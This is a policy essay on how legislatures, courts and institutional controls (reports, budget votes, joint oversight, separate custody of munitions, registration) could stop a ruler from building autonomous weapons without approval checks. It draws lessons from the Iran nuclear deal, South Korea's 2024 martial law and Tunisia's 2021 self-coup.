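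Emily Landau, an Israeli arms control scholar, emphasized disagreement more than procedure. In *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, published in The National Interest, she expected "interpretation wars" over whether a violation had happened and whether it mattered. Governments that had spent years negotiating the nuclear deal would not want to find it had failed. When a research institute reported in 2014 that Iran had fed gas into an advanced centrifuge, Washington told Iran to stop, and Iran replied that the test was allowed.

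Both articles also predicted that Iran would cheat in small steps, each too minor to cause a crisis. A president could do the same by describing the first drones without approval checks as prototypes, the next few hundred as a training batch, and the rest as an emergency purchase.

These critics opposed the deal then being negotiated, so they had a reason to describe the slowest plausible response. They were largely wrong about detection, because Iran told the IAEA in advance when it began to breach the limits in 2019. They were closer to the truth about politics. Over the next three years, the breakout time fell from about a year to under ten days while inspectors watched. Even then, Slavin (2022) found little sense of urgency in Washington in *Will Domestic Politics Trump Nonproliferation in Stalled Iran Deal?*

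Iran did not build a bomb, and apparently never decided to, even though American officials put its breakout time at one to two weeks in July 2024. The condition D + R < B therefore shows whether a ruler could build the weapons before opponents stopped him, but some rulers who could will not try, as Forethought's argument about opportunists suggests.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, concludes that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly had invited an attack instead of deterring one. A ruler with a half-finished autonomous force might be similarly exposed, since his opponents would know that he would be harder to stop later. But few domestic opponents can launch airstrikes, so they have to rely on votes, courts, protests and any soldiers willing to help.

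### When building speeds up and politics does not

Suppose a ruler needs 18 months to build a force without approval checks. If his opponents find out after ten months and take six more to stop him, they succeed two months before the force is ready.

Now suppose AI halves the build time and the detection time. The force is ready after nine months and the opponents find out after five, but legislators and judges still need six months to act, so they finish in month 11, two months too late.

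If AI multiplies the build time and the detection time by the same factor *f*, the opponents have 8*f* months between finding out and losing. They need six, so in this example they fail once AI cuts both times by a quarter (*f* = 0.75). To win at that pace, they would have to find out within three months.

AI could help opponents too, by searching procurement records or drafting a lawsuit overnight. But it would do little to speed up the slowest part, which is getting people who distrust one another to agree that the president is dangerous. If AI could cut the work of leaving out a check from a year to six or seven weeks, as the earlier calculation suggested, even opponents who knew on the first day would have less than two months to act.

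### South Korea, December 2024

In South Korea, opponents defeated a self-coup in one night, though the legal consequences took much longer. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Soldiers and police went to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Just after 1 a.m., the 190 lawmakers who had got inside voted unanimously for him to lift martial law, and at about 4:30 a.m. he said he would.

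| Response | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|
| The Assembly votes against martial law | 2½ hours |
| Yoon backs down | 6 hours |
| The Assembly impeaches him, which suspends his powers | 11 days |
| Investigators arrest him | 43 days |
| The Constitutional Court removes him from office | 4 months |
| A trial court sentences him to life in prison for insurrection | 14½ months |
| Date the appeals court has set for its ruling | Almost 26 months |

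Yoon's opponents learned of the coup at once because he announced it on television. They also knew that under South Korea's constitution, a majority of the Assembly can require the president to lift martial law. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (2024) says lawmakers rushed to the Assembly at midnight because they believed this was the only remedy and that it would work. Thousands of citizens also came, after the opposition leader livestreamed his journey there and asked for help.

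The soldiers' behaviour mattered at least as much. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had ordered troops to break down the door and pull the lawmakers out, and had called the police chief six times. It credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. The German research institute GIGA (2025) reports that troops arrived late and that some stalled or refused orders, though many others complied. It thinks a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

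The legislature acted within two and a half hours, but the soldiers sent to stop it were reluctant. Drones that obeyed the president would not have stalled, and the lawmakers might never have reached the chamber. The vote also worked only because Yoon accepted it. In 1952 President Syngman Rhee ignored a similar resolution and kept martial law in force.

A small loyal force also slowed the response afterwards. Hundreds of Presidential Security Service agents protected Yoon in his residence, and investigators had to give up when they tried to arrest him. They succeeded on 15 January, 15 days after a court issued the warrant. Human guards can decide that the president has lost and let the police in, but opponents would have to defeat or switch off machines that only he controlled.

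Yoon's opponents did far worse before the coup. According to GIGA, he and his circle were planning martial law by March 2024. From July, opposition lawmakers challenged his choices for defence minister and military commands, and speculated that he was preparing to declare it. They were right and had about five months to act, but without proof they had no agreed next step until he declared martial law on television.

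### Impeachment, courts, elections and protest

Most ways of stopping a ruler are slower than a vote on martial law. Impeachment took 11 days in South Korea even though soldiers had just broken into parliament, and the first attempt failed because most of President Yoon's party stayed away from the vote. The Assembly's vote to impeach was enough to suspend him. In the United States, an impeached president keeps all his powers until the Senate convicts him, so the same support for removing him would take longer to have an effect.

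After South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, the Constitutional Court had to decide whether to remove him, but three of its nine seats were empty. The prime minister, who was acting president, refused to fill them, and the Assembly impeached him too. *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025) describes the affair as a four-month constitutional crisis. A president who had filled the court with loyalists beforehand might have returned to office.

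Ordinary courts can move faster if they only have to preserve the existing situation. Anthropic got its preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued. But that injunction let the Pentagon go on replacing Claude, and an order stopping a weapons purchase would interfere much more with the military. The appeals court in the Anthropic case refused to take a much smaller step than that during a war.

Elections come on fixed dates, so they help opponents only if one falls within the time they have to act. In the example with an 18-month build time, the opponents have eight months between finding out and losing. If the country votes every four years and the opponents find out at a random point in the cycle, the chance of an election in those eight months is one in six. When AI halves the build and detection times, the chance falls to one in twelve. A ruler could reduce it further by ordering the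 weapons just after an election.

Mass protest usually takes years. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, twice the rate of the violent ones, but lasted about three years on average. Many faced entrenched governments. A campaign against a president who still has to win the next election could work faster, and South Korean crowds defending their parliament needed only one night.

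Opponents with eight months could probably finish a vote or an emergency lawsuit, and perhaps an impeachment. They would usually not have time for an election or a long campaign. The South Korean times probably understate how long opponents would need, because they start from an event that shocked the whole country. Opponents of a weapons programme would first have to persuade people that a missing line of software was dangerous.

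### How Tunisia's president outlasted his opponents

A ruler whose self-coup survives its first days can remain in power for years. John Chin and Joseph Wright, who helped compile the Colpus dataset of coups since the Second World War, wrote in Asia Times that self-coups have become more common in the past decade. They contrasted Yoon with Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, who was still in power three years after his self-coup.

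On 25 July 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and soldiers kept its members out of the building. He cited an emergency article of the constitution, which let members of parliament ask the Constitutional Court after 30 days whether the emergency still existed. But the court had never been set up, because the parties had spent years failing to agree on its judges. When the 30 days passed, nobody had the authority to rule against him.

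Saied's opponents were also divided. Many Tunisians blamed the largest party in parliament, Ennahda, for a bad economy and a badly handled pandemic, and some celebrated in the streets when he shut parliament down. Several secular parties disliked Ennahda too much to join it against him. The national trade union federation, which could have called a general strike, at first gave him cautious support.

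By the time more people objected, Saied had weakened the institutions they needed to stop him. In February 2022 he dissolved the council that protected judges' independence. In March, members of the suspended parliament met online and voted to cancel his emergency measures, much as South Korean lawmakers later did in person. Saied dissolved parliament the same day, and in June he dismissed 57 judges. He won another term in 2024, after the authorities jailed or disqualified most of his serious rivals.

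The Tunisian vote came eight months after the self-coup, and the South Korean one after two and a half hours. Speed explains only part of the difference in outcome, since Saied was popular in 2021 and Yoon was not. But eight months gave Saied time to govern by decree and make his rule look normal while his opponents were still deciding whether to ally with each other.

Delay can also divide opponents who began united. GIGA reports that South Koreans overwhelmingly opposed martial law at first, but a growing number of conservative groups later rallied behind Yoon. In January 2025 a crowd of his supporters stormed a courthouse and searched for the judge who had approved his detention. If the Constitutional Court had taken a year to rule instead of four months, its judges would have faced greater pressure.

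### When the people who enforce the law are being replaced

Judges and legislators depend on police officers and soldiers to carry out an order to arrest a president or seal a warehouse of drones. If the ruler is replacing those people with machines during the dispute, the response takes longer. In the example with an 18-month build time, a response that takes nine months instead of six would end in month 19, one month too late. Replacing soldiers with weapons that do have approval checks could cause the same delay, because a ruler with a veto could keep those weapons from defending a court.

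Opponents would therefore do better to take the steps that need force while there are still people to carry them out. A legislature could insist that human units guard the capital until it is satisfied with the new weapons, or it could impeach the ruler early. It could publish what it knows and refuse to confirm commanders at any time, since neither step needs force. Many legislatures have little say over weapons, however. South Korea's National Assembly stopped martial law in one night, but according to GIGA it cannot independently review major decisions on defence procurement.

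Opponents who act early, by impeaching a president over a faulty drone order, may turn out to be wrong, and people will stop listening to an opposition that raises the alarm every year. By the time President Yoon declared martial law, South Korea's opposition had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials since he took office. Yoon cited the motions to justify martial law, and the Constitutional Court wrote that they raised concerns about using impeachment as a political weapon.

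### What could serve as an agreed trigger

Opponents could save time by agreeing in advance which event would oblige them to act. The 2015 agreement with Iran had a trigger of this kind for disputes over inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) explains that Iran could delay access to a suspected site for up to 24 days. If it still refused on day 25, it would be in breach and sanctions could return, without anyone having to prove what was inside the site.

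For weapons with approval checks, the trigger could be an event that outsiders can observe without reading any software.

| Possible trigger | Who would see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A combat unit receives weapons without a signed certificate for the check | Auditors, the unit's officers | A rushed purchase in wartime |
| A drone unit trains for months without asking for consent | The approvers | Exercises that involve no firing |
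| The defence ministry refuses a test of randomly chosen weapons | Inspectors | Secrecy about a current operation |
| An armed unit starts reporting directly to the ruler | Senior officers | A specific threat to his life |
| The ruler dismisses an approver before her term ends | The legislature | Misconduct |

Every trigger could have an innocent explanation, so the opponents should agree on a deadline for giving one. It would have to be much shorter than the 24 days that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed for settling disputes over inspectors' access to sites in Iran. Carnegie argued that a 24-day delay would make no real difference there, because inspectors could still find traces of nuclear material years later. A drone unit could load the approved software in an afternoon and leave no such trace.

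A trigger should also depend on the ruler's actions, not his intentions. South Korean courts are still arguing about intentions two years after martial law. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for trying to make the decree look legitimate, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help Yoon, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. It is fair to require proof of intent before sending someone to prison, but if opponents had to prove that a president wanted drones for a coup, he would have the drones long before the verdict.

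If opponents announce which breach will make them act, the ruler can stay just short of it, for example by giving the unchecked drones to a police unit if the rule mentions only the army. *Blocking the Breakout*, from JINSA, an American group that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that governments must identify and declare a "red line" and be ready to enforce it while they still have options. Opponents who declare a line could also count smaller breaches together, so that three late certificates in a year have the same effect as one refused inspection.

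The response needs to be specified as precisely as the trigger. If the agreed event only "raises concerns", opponents will again have to argue over what it means, as in Landau's interpretation wars. A rule could require the legislature to meet within a week and vote on whether the unit may keep its weapons, which would stay locked away until it votes. The ruler could break that rule, but everyone would see him do it, and the soldiers guarding the weapons would know what they had been told to do.

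## Putting controls on building rather than on firing

A legislature has very little time to act if it first hears of an unchecked force when the pilots are already training. It would have more time if the ruler needed someone else's consent to pay for the weapons, develop them or arm them. Controls at that stage also largely avoid the objection that approval checks lose battles, because waiting a week for a signature on a contract is safer than waiting under fire for permission to shoot. But armies in a long war have to change their weapons fast. Ukrainian workshops change radios every week, and no committee could review each change, so a workable rule would cover only the parts and software that handle approval.

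### Reports to Congress

The United States already reviews autonomous weapons before anyone builds them. Directive 3000.09 usually requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops can use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

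Congress has no part in these decisions, but it has used the last three annual defence policy acts to find out about them. The Pentagon now has to:

- brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive;
- report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys;
- notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the review, giving the reason, the weapon and the length of the waiver.

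The waiver rule, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid the rule by renaming the directive.

These laws can shorten the detection time, but they don't let Congress stop a weapon, and the notice may come too late. If AI cut the work of leaving out a check to six or seven weeks, and the ruler's engineers started on the day of the waiver, Congress could have as little as 12 to 19 days left when the notice arrived. A law could require notice 60 days before the waiver takes effect, though commanders would want an exception for emergencies.

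The laws also cover only part of what a ruler might do. Drones that loyal pilots fly by remote control do not need a waiver. The waiver notice does not have to explain who can order the weapon to fire. The rules require no notice when other military documents change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without telling the public. According to the new version, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

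### The directive in late 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth asking how a rewrite would protect testing and human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported later that month that he had received no reply.

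The same order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the government to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Letting a private company supply approval modules and withhold consent would seem to break this rule. But a judge or a committee of Congress is not a commercial entity, so the rule does not exclude official approvers.

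The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the review process into law so that the executive could not remove it alone. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's bill would also require that human operators can supervise a weapon, shut it down and take manual control, and that the weapon records how it chose its targets. A president whose own staff supervised his drones could meet all of these requirements, because none requires a second person's consent. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

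Neither version was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July and that the Senate had not taken up its own. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final act by 3 January 2027.

### Refusing the money

Congress is in a stronger position when the ruler needs its vote than when it has to pass a law to stop him. A president can veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, counting allied independents, so they could not override a veto alone. But either chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill. A minority can also block some steps. In July, 46 senators kept the Senate from taking up the defence bill, because the motion needed 60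 votes and got 50.

Funding laws can control weapons building in detail. The stopgap law that ran to 11 December 2026 barred the Pentagon from starting new programmes, producing items that Congress had not previously funded for production, and raising production rates. A ruler who changed the software on a drone already in production would probably break none of these rules. Congress could also ban spending on autonomous weapons that lack a certified approval check, but someone would still have to refuse payment when the certificate was missing.

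Presidents and their staff have also found money after Congress refused it. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump much less than he wanted for a border wall, so he declared an emergency and moved billions of dollars from military accounts. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolutions. In the 1980s, after Congress had cut off funds for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, members of President Reagan's staff paid for the rebels' weapons with foreign donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

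A ruler could get the few million dollars for a small drone force from many sources. A new combat aircraft costs billions over many years, and he could hardly hide that spending from a legislature or cover it with donations. Budget control is therefore much stronger against heavy weapons than against the small ones that a coup may need.

### Joint oversight of research

Forethought proposes that several government bodies oversee both the development and deployment of military AI. It also suggests contracts that let the government or its supplier veto a particularly dangerous project. The veto holders could be legislators from all the main parties, judges or allied governments.

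The current American review has several approvers, but they have little independence because they all work under the president, who can dismiss them. In February 2025 Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs less than halfway through a four-year term. A panel would restrain a president better if Congress and the courts chose some of its members and he could not remove them.

American policy has been moving the other way. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners received deadlines in early December. The Senate's bill would create a similar command with some power to buy and test its own equipment. A staff member quoted in *SASC's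 $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (Breaking Defense, 2026) said that warfare is changing so quickly that "we need some measure of centralization". Congress could watch one command more easily than dozens of offices, but a ruler would also have fewer people to win over.

An outside veto can work for a time even on the most powerful weapons. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent before the bombing of Japan. It still had bargaining power in January 1948, because the United States wanted its share of Congolese uranium, but it gave up both the veto and two years of that share in return for scientific information.

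Oversight of research would do little about a small drone that needs no research. It would matter more for software that distinguishes the ruler's supporters from his opponents, especially if the panel controlled the test ranges and data the engineers needed.

### Keeping the munitions elsewhere

A drone that carries no explosive is much less dangerous, so a state could give the munitions to a body that the ruler does not command. The United States did something similar with its first nuclear weapons, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held from 1947 instead of the armed forces. The arrangement suited the early designs because crews inserted the nuclear core separately, so the commission could keep the cores. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody, and President Truman refused.

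He began to relent in 1951, during the Korean War, by transferring nine cores to the Air Force. Later designs sealed the core inside the weapon, so the commission could no longer keep the core separately. By then the military also wanted weapons that were ready to use within minutes. Transfers grew through the 1950s, and President Johnson handed over the last finished weapons in 1967.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons restrained the generals but never the president, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let him order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. To restrain a ruler, the custodians would need the right to refuse his order and guards who would obey them instead of him.

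Ordinary explosives are also far harder to keep in separate custody than nuclear cores, because armies store them in many places and use them constantly. If a custodian released munitions for as many drones as Ukraine makes in a month, normal counting errors could hide the loss of enough to arm 300 drones. Separate custody would work better in peacetime, or for a few specialised missiles that units rarely need.

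### Registering autonomous weapons

Officials could also require every autonomous weapon to appear on a public or official register. A soldier who found an unregistered weapon could then tell, without examining its software, that it was unlawful, just as a police officer can stop a car for having no number plate.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register for AI systems in general. Each system would be a legal object tied to an identified person or organisation that answers for it. Digital legal documents attached to the system would set out what it may do, and software would check each action against them as the system runs. An authority could also revoke a system's permission, a power they call a legal kill switch. They wrote mainly for companies and civilian government, but their definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. They list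 defence use and participants outside the framework among the proposal's limits.

For such a register to help against weapons built without the approval check, the registrar would have to test the check and record a digital fingerprint of the software, so that an officer could notice a later change. The register would also have to include remotely piloted drones. If the defence ministry ran it, the ruler could have his own drones added. Blycha and colleagues want an independent register, but they leave open how it would be governed.

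An international register would keep some of the record out of the ruler's control, but governments are far from agreeing on one. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that a conference of more than 120 countries in Geneva ended in November without binding rules on autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 countries wanted them quickly, but the conference required consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The countries will spend two more years on proposals, which may not be binding.

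### Who protects the controls?

A ruler who can build a weapon without an approval check may also be able to remove a control on production by repealing it, cutting its funding and staff, or ignoring it. If a second control protects the first, he can attack that one too, and the same is true of any further control.

The Pentagon's recent record includes mild versions of all three, though nothing suggests that anyone there was planning to seize power. Trump issued a memorandum ordering the rewrite of the directive. His administration asked Congress for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test weapons under the Senate bill. Officials also departed from existing guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and four said their project's requirements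 did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

Forethought counts government oversight among the safeguards that no leader can remove alone. The proposed budget cut supports that view, because Congress can refuse the cut. But officials can leave oversight posts empty without a vote, which is evidence against it. A rule that forbids payment until an inspector signs would give the department a reason to hire inspectors, since vacancies would delay its own purchases.

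The objection would also apply to any other rule, implying that no constitution or election can restrain anyone in power, yet many presidents leave office on time. In 1948 the armed forces could have seized the bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission, but they accepted Truman's refusal to hand them over. That example is weaker evidence about rulers, though, because the generals were obeying a president and a ruler has no superior.

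### Where the regress stops

The regress stops when a ruler needs something that he cannot make in time or order someone to hand over. This has to be a person or a resource outside the weapon, because he could get around another technical lock by building weapons without it. If engineers designed chips that run only software signed by several independent bodies, for instance, he could build drones with other chips.

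| Control | Who can refuse | What the ruler needs from them | Against small drones | Against combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Nobody | Nothing | Early warning only | Early warning only |
| Budget votes | The legislature | Money | Weak | Strong |
| Joint oversight of research | Panel members he cannot dismiss | Test ranges and data | Weak, unless they choose their own targets | Fairly strong |
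| Separate custody | Guards he does not command | Munitions | Weak once units hold stocks | Stronger for scarce missiles |
| Registration | Officers who reject unregistered weapons | Bases, crews and supplies | Depends on those officers | Depends on those officers, but the aircraft are easier to see |

These ratings are judgements, since no state has tested the controls against a ruler building an unchecked force. Foreign makers of parts and chips are also beyond his command, but they sell small-drone parts so widely that he could probably find a willing supplier.

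Even the strong entries depend on people to refuse. A vote against funding works because a payments officer does not release the money and a contractor does not work for free. A statute makes refusing easier, because they can point to a missing certificate instead of accusing the president of planning a coup. If the state automates its payment offices and depots, the ruler may need only the cooperation of whoever controls the software. A law that keeps humans in those posts would therefore help protect the controls.

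The controls also protect less if the same group runs all the bodies responsible for them. If a ruler's loyal party controls the legislature, appoints the panel and runs the register, he may need to persuade only its leaders. Elections on different dates, fixed terms and members from opposing parties make it harder for him to gain control of every body before his weapons are ready.
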